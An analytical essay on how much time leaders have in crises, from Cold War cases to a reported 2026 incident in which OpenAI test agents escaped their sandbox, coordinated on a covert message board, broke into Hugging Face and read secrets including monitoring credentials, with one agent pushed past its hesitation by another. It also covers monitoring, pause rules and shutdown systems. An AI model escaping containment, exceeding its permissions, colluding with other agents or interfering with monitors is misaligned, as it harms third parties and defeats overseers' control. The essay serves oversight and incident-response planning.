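# How much time AI-related crises would leave decision-makers

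## What makes a crisis urgent, and how long have leaders had in the past?

Crisis decision-making is the study of how leaders choose when something they value is in danger and they have limited time to respond. Most of what scholars know about it comes from diplomacy and war. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI systems can break into computer networks, trade securities or advise commanders faster than people can follow. In any such crisis, a head of government or a company's chief executive may tell a doubting adviser that there is no time for objections. This is a factual claim, which anyone can check if they can estimate how much time is left and how long it would take to hear the adviser.

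The political scientist Charles Hermann gave an influential definition of a crisis in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*. A crisis threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, surprises them, and "restricts the amount of time available for response before the decision is transformed". The last trait matters most here. It means that leaders have only a short time to act before they face a different and usually worse choice.

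Each trait is a matter of degree. Hermann used the three scales as the axes of a cube, with each of its eight corners representing a pure type of situation. The column on handling below gives his hypotheses, and his examples, all from the American government's point of view, match the corners only roughly.

| Situation | Threat | Time | Awareness | Expected handling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
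| Crisis | High | Short | Surprise | A few top officials decide on thin information | Cuban missiles, 1962 |
| Innovative | High | Extended | Surprise | Officials search widely and welcome new ideas | Britain ends aid to Greece, 1947 |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Anticipated | Officials carry out an existing plan | Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| Deliberative | High | Extended | Anticipated | Many agencies bargain | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |
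| Circumstantial | Low | Short | Surprise | The outcome depends on whatever else is going on | Hungarian uprising, 1956 |
| Inertia | Low | Extended | Surprise | Offices talk and often decide nothing | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |
| Administrative | Low | Short | Anticipated | Middle-level officials act if they feel confident | Loss of a U-2 spy plane, 1960 |
| Routinised | Low | Extended | Anticipated | Officials follow standing procedure | China's seat at the United Nations |

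A serious threat does not necessarily leave leaders little time to respond, though it is easy to assume that it does. In June 1961 Moscow gave the Western powers six months to take their troops out of Berlin, or it would sign its own peace treaty with East Germany. American officials found this very threatening, but they had time to respond, and they spent it arguing among themselves and with their allies.

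Even when a threat is grave and time is short, objectors can still have a say if they are heard beforehand. In a reflexive situation, officials have foreseen the event and written a plan. The plan may include a pre-authorised response, which is an action that leaders approve before a crisis so that staff or machines can take it without asking. Hermann worried that officials who had already thought about a problem might follow the plan almost by reflex and not consider any major alternative.

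Hermann defined the traits of a crisis by what decision-makers perceive, since people act on the situation as they see it. But he also held that time is a measurable property of the situation, because most situations change after some definite period whether or not officials notice. For example, a missile site becomes ready to fire on a certain day. An outsider can therefore tell leaders that their sense of urgency is mistaken.

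The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, the largest catalogue of such events, collects data on military crises between states from 1918 onwards. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, by the project's founders, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities and "finite time for response". This definition is looser because it omits surprise and requires the response time to be "finite" rather than "short".

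The finite-time condition covers a wide range of situations. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, apply it to "near crises", in which leaders perceive a threat and finite time but no heightened likelihood of fighting. One of their cases is Turkey in 1950, after Bulgaria decreed that it would deport its Turkish residents within three months. They describe Turkey as acting under substantial time pressure, which is fair given the number of refugees it might have to house, but three months is still long enough for a government to hear objections to its plans. *Preparing for the Next Foreign Policy Crisis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, broadens the condition slightly to include a belief that there is a "finite or optimal" time to respond. After an optimal time has passed, action is still possible but less effective. Much of the literature therefore uses "crisis"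 for any situation in which leaders faced some time pressure, and readers can tell little from the label about how long those leaders had.

### A test for "there is no time"

The following terms make it possible to check the leader's claim. The *decision-maker* is the person or small group with authority to choose the response. The on-call staff who first see an alarm usually lack that authority. The *decision window* runs from when the decision-maker learns of a problem to when waiting longer would remove an important option. The *detection lag* comes before that window and runs from the start of the event until someone able to act knows of it. *Consultation time* is the time needed to ask advisers, including those likely to object, and hear their answers. A *holding action* is a quick and largely reversible step, such as halting trading or pausing the training of an AI model, that limits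 harm while leaders consider the larger decision.

Write W for the decision window, H for the time that the best available holding action would add, and C for consultation time. Time pressure then excludes advisers only if

C > W + H.

An invented example shows how much the last term can matter. At 02:00 an AI system that controls a city's water treatment works starts adding far too much chlorine. The night engineer notices at 02:50, a detection lag of 50 minutes, and the mayor learns of it at 03:00. The overdosed water will reach the city's main pipes at 03:40, and after that nobody can keep it out of the network, so the mayor has a window of 40 minutes. The large decision is whether to shut off the whole city's water for several days. Hearing from the health department, the engineers and the fire chief, who opposes a shutdown because his crews need the hydrants, would take three hours.

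The engineer can give the mayor time for the 180-minute consultation by closing one valve between the works and the mains. The mayor would be right that there is no time if the window stayed at 40 minutes, but with the valve closed the city can live on its storage tanks for 12 hours, which extends the window to 12 hours and 40 minutes. The consultation ends at 06:00 and the tanks run dry at 15:40, so the mayor has 9 hours and 40 minutes to spare.

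The claim would be true if the holding action added less than 140 minutes. If the tanks held only two hours of water, for example, there would not be enough time for the full consultation. Consulting fewer people takes less time, so even then the mayor could phone the fire chief alone, which might take ten minutes. Faster detection also lengthens the window. If the engineer had noticed the fault half an hour sooner and told the mayor as promptly, the window would have been 70 minutes.

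There are fair objections to this test. Leaders seldom know how long the window is, and when an engineer estimates 40 minutes, the actual time may be anywhere from 15 to 90. This uncertainty is mostly a reason to take the holding action first and argue afterwards. Somebody has to decide on the holding action with little advice, so it should be easy to undo. A leader may also decline it because of its drawbacks, but advisers can dispute that judgement. Finally, some events allow no holding action. Hermann gave the detection of a launched ballistic missile attack as a case with less time than any of his historical crises.

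*Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long consultation takes in the United States government. It is meant for crises with a lead time of hours or days. The first six hours are for orientation: whether embassy staff are safe, what has happened, how the crisis is likely to escalate, and whether senior officials need to meet. The questions a dissenter would press, such as the risk of inaction, the competing objectives and the assumptions that need testing, come between 24 and 72 hours. A minister with two hours could not work through the list. But the list covers an entire foreign policy response, and the test above requires only enough time to put one question to the people who disagree.

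In the same checklist, Stares and Ladnier estimate that public statements take hours, while military and economic measures typically take days to weeks. Advisers can discuss a measure while others prepare it. If sanctions will take four days to draft, a leader who orders them still has those four days to hear why they might fail.

Fixed procedures like those pilots and surgeons follow would be simpler than argument, but they can't adequately replace it in policymaking. *American Crisis Management for a New Era*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that policymakers can choose among different goals, while pilots and surgeons cannot. When an adviser challenges policymakers, much of the disagreement is about the goal.

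### How long past crises lasted

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, the current release of the data, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 instances of a state taking part in one as a crisis actor. For each instance, coders record the number of days from when the state's leaders perceived the trigger to their major response. They count the day of the trigger as day 1, so a government that responded within the hour gets the same value as one that responded shortly before midnight. Researchers can therefore use the data to distinguish days from weeks, but not to determine whether a leader had 40 minutes or 14 hours. The count also excludes any detection lag, because it begins only when the leaders perceive the trigger.

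In dated cases from Hermann's essay, leaders had from several days to about three months, but he chose the cases as illustrations, so their average would not be meaningful. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman first met his advisers on the evening of Sunday 25 June and committed American ground forces early on Friday 30 June. He and his advisers thought the time extremely short, although they had more than four days. India's urgent request for arms in October 1962, during its border war with China, brought the first American shipments within a week. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it would stop paying for the defence of Greece from 1 April, which left 39 days. Britain and France attacked Egypt about three months after it nationalised the Suez Canal. In the meantime they tried a users' conference and the United Nations while coordinating their forces.

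The Berlin blockade is the most instructive of these cases. Soviet forces began to stop traffic into the city on 24 June 1948. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, called for an airlift to start the next day as an interim measure. A month later, the president and his advisers agreed to expand the airlift and continue it for as long as the blockade lasted. They could stop it at any time, and by keeping the city supplied it gave them weeks to decide what to do, longer than the city's dwindling stocks would have allowed.

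Part of the hurry in 1948 came from a wish to reassure Europeans, and this is a common reason for speed: delay looks weak. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 and describe a dilemma. Quick violence may convince an adversary that a state is strong, and at the same time make the adversary doubt that the state would keep a bargain. Restraint has the opposite pair of effects. They also see some indication that the early stages are the most volatile, because neither side yet knows how the other will read its actions. If so, the hours in which leaders feel the strongest pull to act are also those in which a wrong guess about the opponent costs most. (A deadline that exists only for the sake of appearances is also one that the leader can move.)

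Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, measure the length of a whole crisis, from the day the first state perceives it to the day the last state perceives that it has ended. A single crisis may involve many decisions, each with its own window, so its length is a poor guide to how long any one leader had. It gives some indication of whether there were pauses in which to reconsider.

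Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, split the project's written accounts of 475 of these crises into steps, where a step is a sentence that describes at least one event. The crises ran from 2 steps to 68, with a median of 13. These counts can't be converted to days, because steps are units of narrative and the accounts of recent crises tend to be longer. The study is more useful for showing how crises unfolded. Some resolved almost at once, some began to wind down and then flared up again, and others subsided in stages. Douglass and colleagues read this as rounds of fighting and bargaining with breaks between them. Leaders who had no time at the start of a crisis may therefore have had plenty a few days later.

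The near crises that Iakhnis and James collected are a rough guide to how long crises last in calendar time. They were milder than full crises, since none carried a heightened likelihood of fighting. Of the 68 cases on their list that began between 1921 and February 1992, nine ended within a week and nineteen lasted more than a year. The median, calculated from their dates, is about four months. The shortest, over the kidnapping of an American embassy employee in 1959, lasted a day, while a dispute between Britain and Libya lasted fifteen years. Because "finite time" has varied this much, the range matters more than the median.

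None of this shows whose views were heard. The ICB coders record how many people shaped a state's major response (one to four, five to ten, or more than ten), but they count only political leaders, not advisers.

### Perceived urgency and the circle of advisers

*Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, by Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton, examines 81 crises that crossed borders or jurisdictions, including terrorist attacks, currency collapses and chemical spills. Graduate students at Syracuse University wrote up each case to a fixed outline, and a working group rejected about 30 per cent of all the cases written as too thin. For the rest, pairs of trained coders recorded how threatening the policymakers had thought the crisis was, whether it had surprised them, and whether they had seen it as leaving short or extended time.

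Policymakers saw a high threat in 77 of the 81 cases, but they thought time was short in only 22 of those 77, or 29 per cent. In half of the 77, they had foreseen the crisis and did not think time was short. A chief of staff to Lithuania's prime minister and a head of disaster relief in a Chinese province told Hermann and Dayton that they spend their days dealing with events of this kind.

| How policymakers saw the event | Cases | Authority moved to the top | Developed several options | One dominant way of framing the event | Followed from earlier decisions |
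|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended time, anticipated | 39 | 46% | 65% | 83% | 18% |
| Extended time, surprise | 16 | 67% | 83% | 75% | 33% |
| Short time, anticipated | 7 | 67% | 45% | 92% | 12% |
| Short time, surprise | 15 | 61% | 71% | 100% | 71% |

The column on authority shows that decisions moved to the top just as often when policymakers were surprised but believed they had time as when time was short. Decisions stayed with a wider group only when leaders had both expected the event and thought it could wait. So when a leader consults fewer people after an unexpected event, surprise may explain it as well as lack of time does.

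When policymakers had little time and the event was also a surprise, they settled on one dominant frame in every case, and 71 per cent of their decisions grew out of earlier ones. They were also less likely to be unsure how to define the crisis (47 per cent, against 73 per cent of those who had expected the event and had time). They judged themselves fairly successful more often than not, but Hermann and Dayton suspect that such groups find it hard to take in bad news about their own choices. If so, their favourable judgements are poor evidence that those choices worked.

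The study's results warrant some caution. The groups are small, and Hermann and Dayton treat results as significant at the 0.10 level, which is lenient. Seven cases cannot produce a share of 92 per cent, so the percentages in the third row must be based on some unit other than the case. Most important, the coders recorded how much time policymakers believed they had, so those who wrongly thought time was short are grouped with those who were right.

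Leaders' beliefs and actions can extend the time they have to respond to a crisis. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, for example, surprised President George H. W. Bush and his advisers. They thought they could gain time with Saudi help, and they used that time to assemble a coalition, troops and money before the war.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case in which leaders had a few days, feared they had fewer, and spent the time debating what to do. It meets every part of Hermann's definition. Hermann sets the deadline at the point when the Soviet missiles in Cuba became operational, because after that the United States could hardly remove them without risking that some would be launched in retaliation.

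The first missiles had reached Cuba in September. An American U-2 photographed their sites on 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy heard that evening but let President John F. Kennedy sleep, partly because a sudden night meeting would have drawn attention. Kennedy learned the next morning, Tuesday 16 October. The detection lag was therefore about a month, and for most of that time no one in Washington had evidence of the missiles.

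That morning Kennedy's advisers knew the Soviet Union was building launch sites in Cuba for medium-range missiles that could reach Washington. They had not found any nuclear warheads, and they thought the missiles were not yet ready to fire. Guesses about when the missiles would be ready ranged from days to about two weeks. The advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against an American invasion.

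If Kennedy had had to decide immediately, he would probably have ordered an air strike. In the White House recording of the first meeting, he says towards the end that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, but he leaves open whether to hit other targets as well, or to invade. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently as he did. The recording is stronger evidence than the interview because he spoke before he knew how the week would end, rather than after his policy had worked. What he said in the meeting also fits Hermann's hypothesis that decisions in a crisis tend towards under-reaction or over-reaction.

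Secrecy first gave the advisers time. Moscow did not know that Washington had discovered the missiles, so it had no reason to issue a threat or speed up its work, and neither Congress nor the newspapers were demanding an answer. Kennedy kept his public appointments, and when he received the Soviet foreign minister on 18 October, he did not mention the photographs. Meanwhile his advisers changed their minds, some of them more than once. George Ball, a senior State Department official, compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for the strike, as did the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who made their case directly to Kennedy on 19 October. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed giving up American bases in exchange for the missiles' removal, and several colleagues criticized the idea harshly. On 20 October Kennedy chose a naval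 blockade. The next day the general who would have led the air strike told him that it would probably miss some of the missiles.

Consultation had taken about four days. It would not have gone on indefinitely, because by 21 October two newspapers had pieced together much of the story and held it back only at the administration's request. Secrecy also kept congressional leaders out of the consultation. They heard only a couple of hours before Kennedy's televised speech on 22 October, too late to change anything, and several of them wanted an invasion.

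Kennedy proclaimed the blockade on Tuesday 23 October, and it began the next morning. It gave him more time to decide, because it stopped further weapons from arriving while leaving him free to lift it at any time or order an air strike. For five more days the two governments exchanged letters and his advisers kept disagreeing about terms.

But the blockade did nothing to stop work on the missiles already in Cuba. By 27 October the CIA judged most of the medium-range sites operational. The deadline that had made the crisis urgent on the 16th had more or less passed, yet a strike was still possible, though far more dangerous. Those who had pressed for an early strike were right that waiting would add to the danger, but if they thought it would leave nothing to decide, they were wrong. Many decision windows probably close gradually, as this one did, which makes it easy for anyone in a hurry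 to treat the earliest point in the closing as the final deadline.

The added days also carried risk. Douglass and colleagues fitted a model to the record to predict how much longer the Cuban crisis would last. The predicted time shortens after a series of calming moves, then lengthens again when a U-2 is shot down over Cuba on 27 October, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to respond to such an attack by bombing the battery responsible. Kennedy delayed the response, and Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles.

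## How fast do automated cyber incidents move, and who has to decide?

Kennedy's advisers argued for four days before he chose the blockade. AI agents can break into a company's computers and copy its data in less time than that, so cyberattacks are a good place to look for crises that move too fast for leaders to consult advisers. (An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, running commands and choosing its next step from the results.) The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents, and nobody had told them to break in.

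The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a "sandbox", an environment with no direct access to the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The agents got out and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass. Most of the times below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August, which lists events in a table, many timed to the minute. The report is the account of the company whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face had published its own timeline a month earlier. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by noze, found that nothing in that timeline contradicted what OpenAI had said by then.

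### From the first warning to the full stop

The table counts from the moment the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. All times are UTC.

| Date and time | Event | Distance from the first commands | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices at about this time | 46 days before | No decision to stop on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | 14 days before | On-call staff advise that the test can go on |
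| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 days 20 hours before | Responders take a server offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | 4 days before | Not stated |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days 16 hours before | Nobody |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 | Nobody |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have high-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours after | Nobody |
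| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 46 hours after | Hugging Face's security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | 7 days 20 hours after | Responders investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 days 1 hour after | Responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 9 days after | Responders at both companies |
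| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 14 days after | OpenAI |

In late May, agents in a training run reached the open internet through a server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. They had also turned the server into a message board for one another. An internal team saw signs of both. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

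After the alert on 27 June, staff worked out much of what was happening. They traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving around the internal network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

A week later, the agents were so active that the server failed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and had a rebuilt server running 5 hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. The rebuild closed the escape route they knew about and happened to wipe the message board. Within 47 hours of the rebuild, and about a day after the tests resumed, the agents had found another way out.

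The attack itself began on a Saturday afternoon. According to noze, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 and at 22:43 used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights in several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. They gained those rights 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first commands. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and 7,677 of them fell on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. Reviewing that day's actions at one minute each would have taken 128 hours. The attack was therefore a *machine-speed event*, in which harmful steps follow one another faster than people can review them one by one.

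However, Hugging Face's security team did not have to review them to end the attack, which it did by cutting network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. If so, the team detected the attack 32 to 46 hours after the first commands and removed the agents within 14 hours of that. Several of the company's security tools had picked up signals during the weekend, but nothing had raised the priority of those signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, its incident of 5 July and its alert of 19 July also fell on weekends, which may be chance.

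OpenAI took longer to respond once it had an alert. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems and took control of one of the machines the test environment ran on. The full stop took days longer. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

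### Who had time, and who knew

By 11 July, OpenAI had lost the chance to keep its agents out of other companies' systems. How long people had to act before then depended on when they learned of the problem. The team that noticed the agents in late May had about 46 days, and the on-call staff in June had 14. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July had just under six days and lacked the most important fact. OpenAI doesn't mention its executives until after responders had worked out the scope of the activity, on or after 19 July, when it was too late to prevent the attack.

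An executive at OpenAI could therefore have said truthfully on 20 July that there had been no time to consult anyone about preventing the breach. This was because the warnings had stayed for weeks with people who either did not see what they meant or did not pass them on, not because the agents moved quickly.

By the test from the previous section, there was clearly time to consult on 27 June. Even a slow consultation with security staff, safety researchers and the managers who wanted the test results would have taken a few days, and there were 14 left. Pausing the test as a holding action would have added as many more days as anyone wanted, and would only have delayed an internal evaluation. The restart on 7 July is even harder to defend on grounds of time, because no outside event required the tests to resume that day, and somebody could first have asked what else the agents had been doing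 on the server.

This judgement has the benefit of hindsight. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing something close to what it is supposed to do, and the staff on call did not know that it would attack another company. They were also busy. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The Straits Times ran the report as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. (An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the report contained inaccuracies but did not name any.) These are good reasons why a tired person might have missed the danger, but they are also reasons to bring in someone less busy, and there was time to do so.

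The record does not show whether anyone at OpenAI argued for a stop in May or June. The only recorded objections from the days of the attack came from a few of the agents, which wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and declined to take part. Another agent paused over whether it had permission, then resumed after a different agent approved the step and gave it a six-minute deadline. No person read any of this as it happened, because OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests.

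### How quickly intruders move

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent most of their time looking for a way in. After they regained internet access on 8 July, 88 hours passed before they ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and 10 July was one of the two quietest days in the log. Once they found a way in, they moved quickly. On 11 July, an agent posted internal credentials for others to use 26 minutes after the first leak of those credentials. Later that day, signals from several servers under the agents' control arrived within two hours of the first command.

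The number of agents also adds to the pace. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which went on to join the attack (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hundreds of agents can try different things at once, whereas a human intruder who finds a stolen password has to decide what to try first.

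An earlier attack was even faster. On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an intruder, apparently an AI agent, get into a publicly reachable programming notebook and then copy a database. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that this took under an hour. Both firms work in computer security, where alarming cases attract attention, so this single intrusion shows how short the window can be but not what is typical.

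Defenders have traditionally counted on having time to install a fix between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use by attackers. In the Hugging Face case they often had none, because the agents found several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The agents escaped again 47 hours after OpenAI rebuilt its server, so the rebuild contained them for roughly that long. A leader who isolates a system to gain time for debate should therefore ask what would show that the isolation had failed.

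AI can also shorten the time advisers need to work out what happened. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack from its logs and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse attack code, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An organisation that has chosen and tested such a model beforehand can brief its leaders sooner.

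### The 30-minute rule

After the attack, OpenAI connected its monitoring of models' reasoning to an alarm system. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June somebody had to make a case for stopping the test, whereas under the rule it stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI chose the thirty-minute deadline, and when it runs out the test pauses and staff can restart it. A deadline that ends in an irreversible step is much more dangerous to anyone who still has doubts.

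If the rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, about five hours before they began to do so and 2 hours and 10 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would not have helped on 11 July, when OpenAI had no alert to respond to, so monitoring matters more for that day. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and improving its monitors to catch that kind of behaviour, so the next incident will be a fairer test of the system.

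Thirty minutes may still be too slow for some attacks. OpenAI's goal for notifying staff after a monitor flags something is also 30 minutes, so in a bad case an agent might run for an hour before anyone pauses it. The agents at Hugging Face were still hours away from controlling its clusters an hour after their first command, but the intruder that Sysdig observed had finished within an hour.

The rule also depends on how staff classify an alert. The people who investigated the June alert knew it was real but thought the activity was acceptable in a hacking test. A team under pressure to deliver results could make the same judgement today by calling an alert minor, or false because the agent was "only" doing its task.

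OpenAI is building tools that would end an evaluation if paged staff do not answer within a short time, and it eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic. Pre-authorising a shutdown is easy to justify for an internal test, where a false alarm wastes computing time and annoys researchers. But the shutdown system is also vulnerable to interference. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and one of Reuters' sources described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Leaders who plan to rely on a shutdown system need to know whether the models it monitors could interfere with it.

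Senior leaders still have a lot to decide under such a scheme, but few of the decisions must be made immediately. They decide which alerts count as severe and how much delay to research they will accept. After a pause, they or someone they appoint must decide whether to restart and whether to tell outsiders. In its plan, OpenAI says it will clarify who holds several of these powers, including the powers to isolate systems and approve their return to service. All of these decisions leave time for a challenging adviser, someone willing to dispute the course the leader prefers. For example, an engineer who thinks the threshold for a severe alert is too high can argue about it for weeks before any alarm sounds.

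Delegation also has a drawback for leaders, as the June alert shows. When staff are allowed to handle an alarm themselves, senior leaders may never hear about a decision to carry on, and so lose time to respond without knowing it. A company could reduce this risk by requiring staff to report decisions to continue after a serious alert as well as decisions to stop. Leaders would have more to read, and a company with thousands of alerts would have to be selective, but people outside the original team would get a chance to object.

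### When disconnecting does harm

The strongest argument against leaving such choices to technical staff is that the Hugging Face case was unusually easy. Cutting off the affected machines may have inconvenienced some users, and pausing ExploitGym hurt nobody. A more serious attack could hit a bank or a hospital, as Forlini mentions. Disconnecting the network there might stop payments or treatment, and a head of security has no obvious authority to accept that harm on everyone else's behalf.

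Suppose an AI agent gets into the network of a group of six hospitals on a Saturday night. The on-call engineer notices at 23:00 and reaches the chief executive at 23:15. At the pace of the May attack, the agent could reach the system that controls prescriptions by midnight. Disconnecting the whole network would stop it, but doctors would lose access to test results and drug records, and ambulances would have to go elsewhere. The chief executive would need 90 minutes to hear from the medical director, the head of emergency care and the security team.

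The chief executive cannot hear them all in 45 minutes. The engineer may be able to cut only the hospitals' connections to the outside world, so that the wards can still use their internal systems. If that delays the agent by two hours, the chief executive has 165 minutes, enough for the full consultation with 75 minutes left over. If the partial step is impossible or fails, the chief executive still has time for a ten-minute call to the head of emergency care, who knows which patients a shutdown would endanger.

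The argument for senior approval is therefore sound, but it requires leaders to be within reach, and it does not show that they must decide alone. A plan that requires the chief executive's consent can delay the response if the chief executive is asleep with the phone off. Naming a deputy with the same authority would be an easy way to solve that problem.

An intruder who already controls a power network's switches could cut off a city within seconds of deciding to, leaving no time for consultation. Only a protective system or an operator with prior authority could respond fast enough. In payments, the harm from a stoppage depends heavily on when it happens. Suspending transfers at three on a Sunday morning might pass almost unnoticed, while doing so on the day most people are paid could leave families unable to buy food. The operator and its regulator could agree beforehand that staff may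 suspend transfers briefly at night but must call a senior official during the day, somewhat as stock exchanges set conditions for halting trade.

Such plans should be debated while they are being written, because security specialists will probably write them, and they see the danger of an intruder more clearly than the danger of an idle ward. An attacker might also trigger an automatic disconnection on purpose, to cause the stoppage the hospital fears. A hospital would therefore be unwise to copy OpenAI's rule unchanged. A default of stopping within 30 minutes makes sense where stopping is nearly harmless. Where it isn't, the plan should have staff take the smallest step that contains the intruder and leave the larger decision to someone who is responsible for patients.

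### Attribution, disclosure and retaliation

Once engineers have contained an attack, leaders face questions that the speed of the attack does not force them to answer at once, the most delicate being who did it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which AI model had been involved or whose it was. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and according to Reuters' sources, it called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the hack.

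OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, its responders asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found during their own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face told them it had already revoked the credentials because of the July attack, and so they discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Attribution had taken seven days from the last action on Hugging Face's systems and nine from the first command, and might have taken much longer if nobody had called.

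Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes. In the week before 20 July, officials who wanted to respond quickly would have known that an AI agent had attacked an important technology company, and could easily have blamed a rival they already suspected. A government that retaliated on 17 July would have been guessing who was responsible. That same day, OpenAI, whose agent had carried out the attack, was asking Hugging Face whether its data was safe.

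Fast attribution is useful. While nobody knew where the attack had come from, its source remained active, and between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. They might have attacked another company instead. But to address this danger, a government needed to warn other possible victims and ask AI developers to check their own logs, and it could have done both within hours without accusing anybody. Retaliation would not have stopped the agents and could wait for evidence.

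Both companies disclosed their initial findings fairly quickly and described them as incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged responsibility on 21 July, a day after linking its agents to the attack. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, 37 days after making the link. In the meantime, OpenAI was briefing the board committee that oversees safety and security and had brought in outside investigators. Its leaders therefore had access to people who could challenge them about what to publish, though it is unclear from the record whether anyone did.

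Legal duties set few firm deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage in the breach.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the incident as an example. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena about five weeks after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, preferred to negotiate. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI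 attack*, he describes meeting OpenAI's executives and asking them to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. He made the requests public on 25 July, twelve days after his security team had shut the agents out.

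## How much time does a market cascade leave regulators and ministers?

In a market cascade, falling prices cause more selling, which makes prices fall further. Share prices can collapse faster than a regulator or finance minister can respond, so stock exchanges let machines stop trading without human approval. They were doing this long before OpenAI planned automatic shutdowns.

The first sales in a market cascade can have any cause. Once prices have dropped far enough, some owners' holdings are sold automatically under stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell at a chosen lower price. Other owners bought with borrowed money and must sell when their lenders ask for more security. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, see price moves they can't explain, so they offer to buy less or withdraw. With fewer buyers left, the next sale of the same size lowers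 the price further and sets off more selling.

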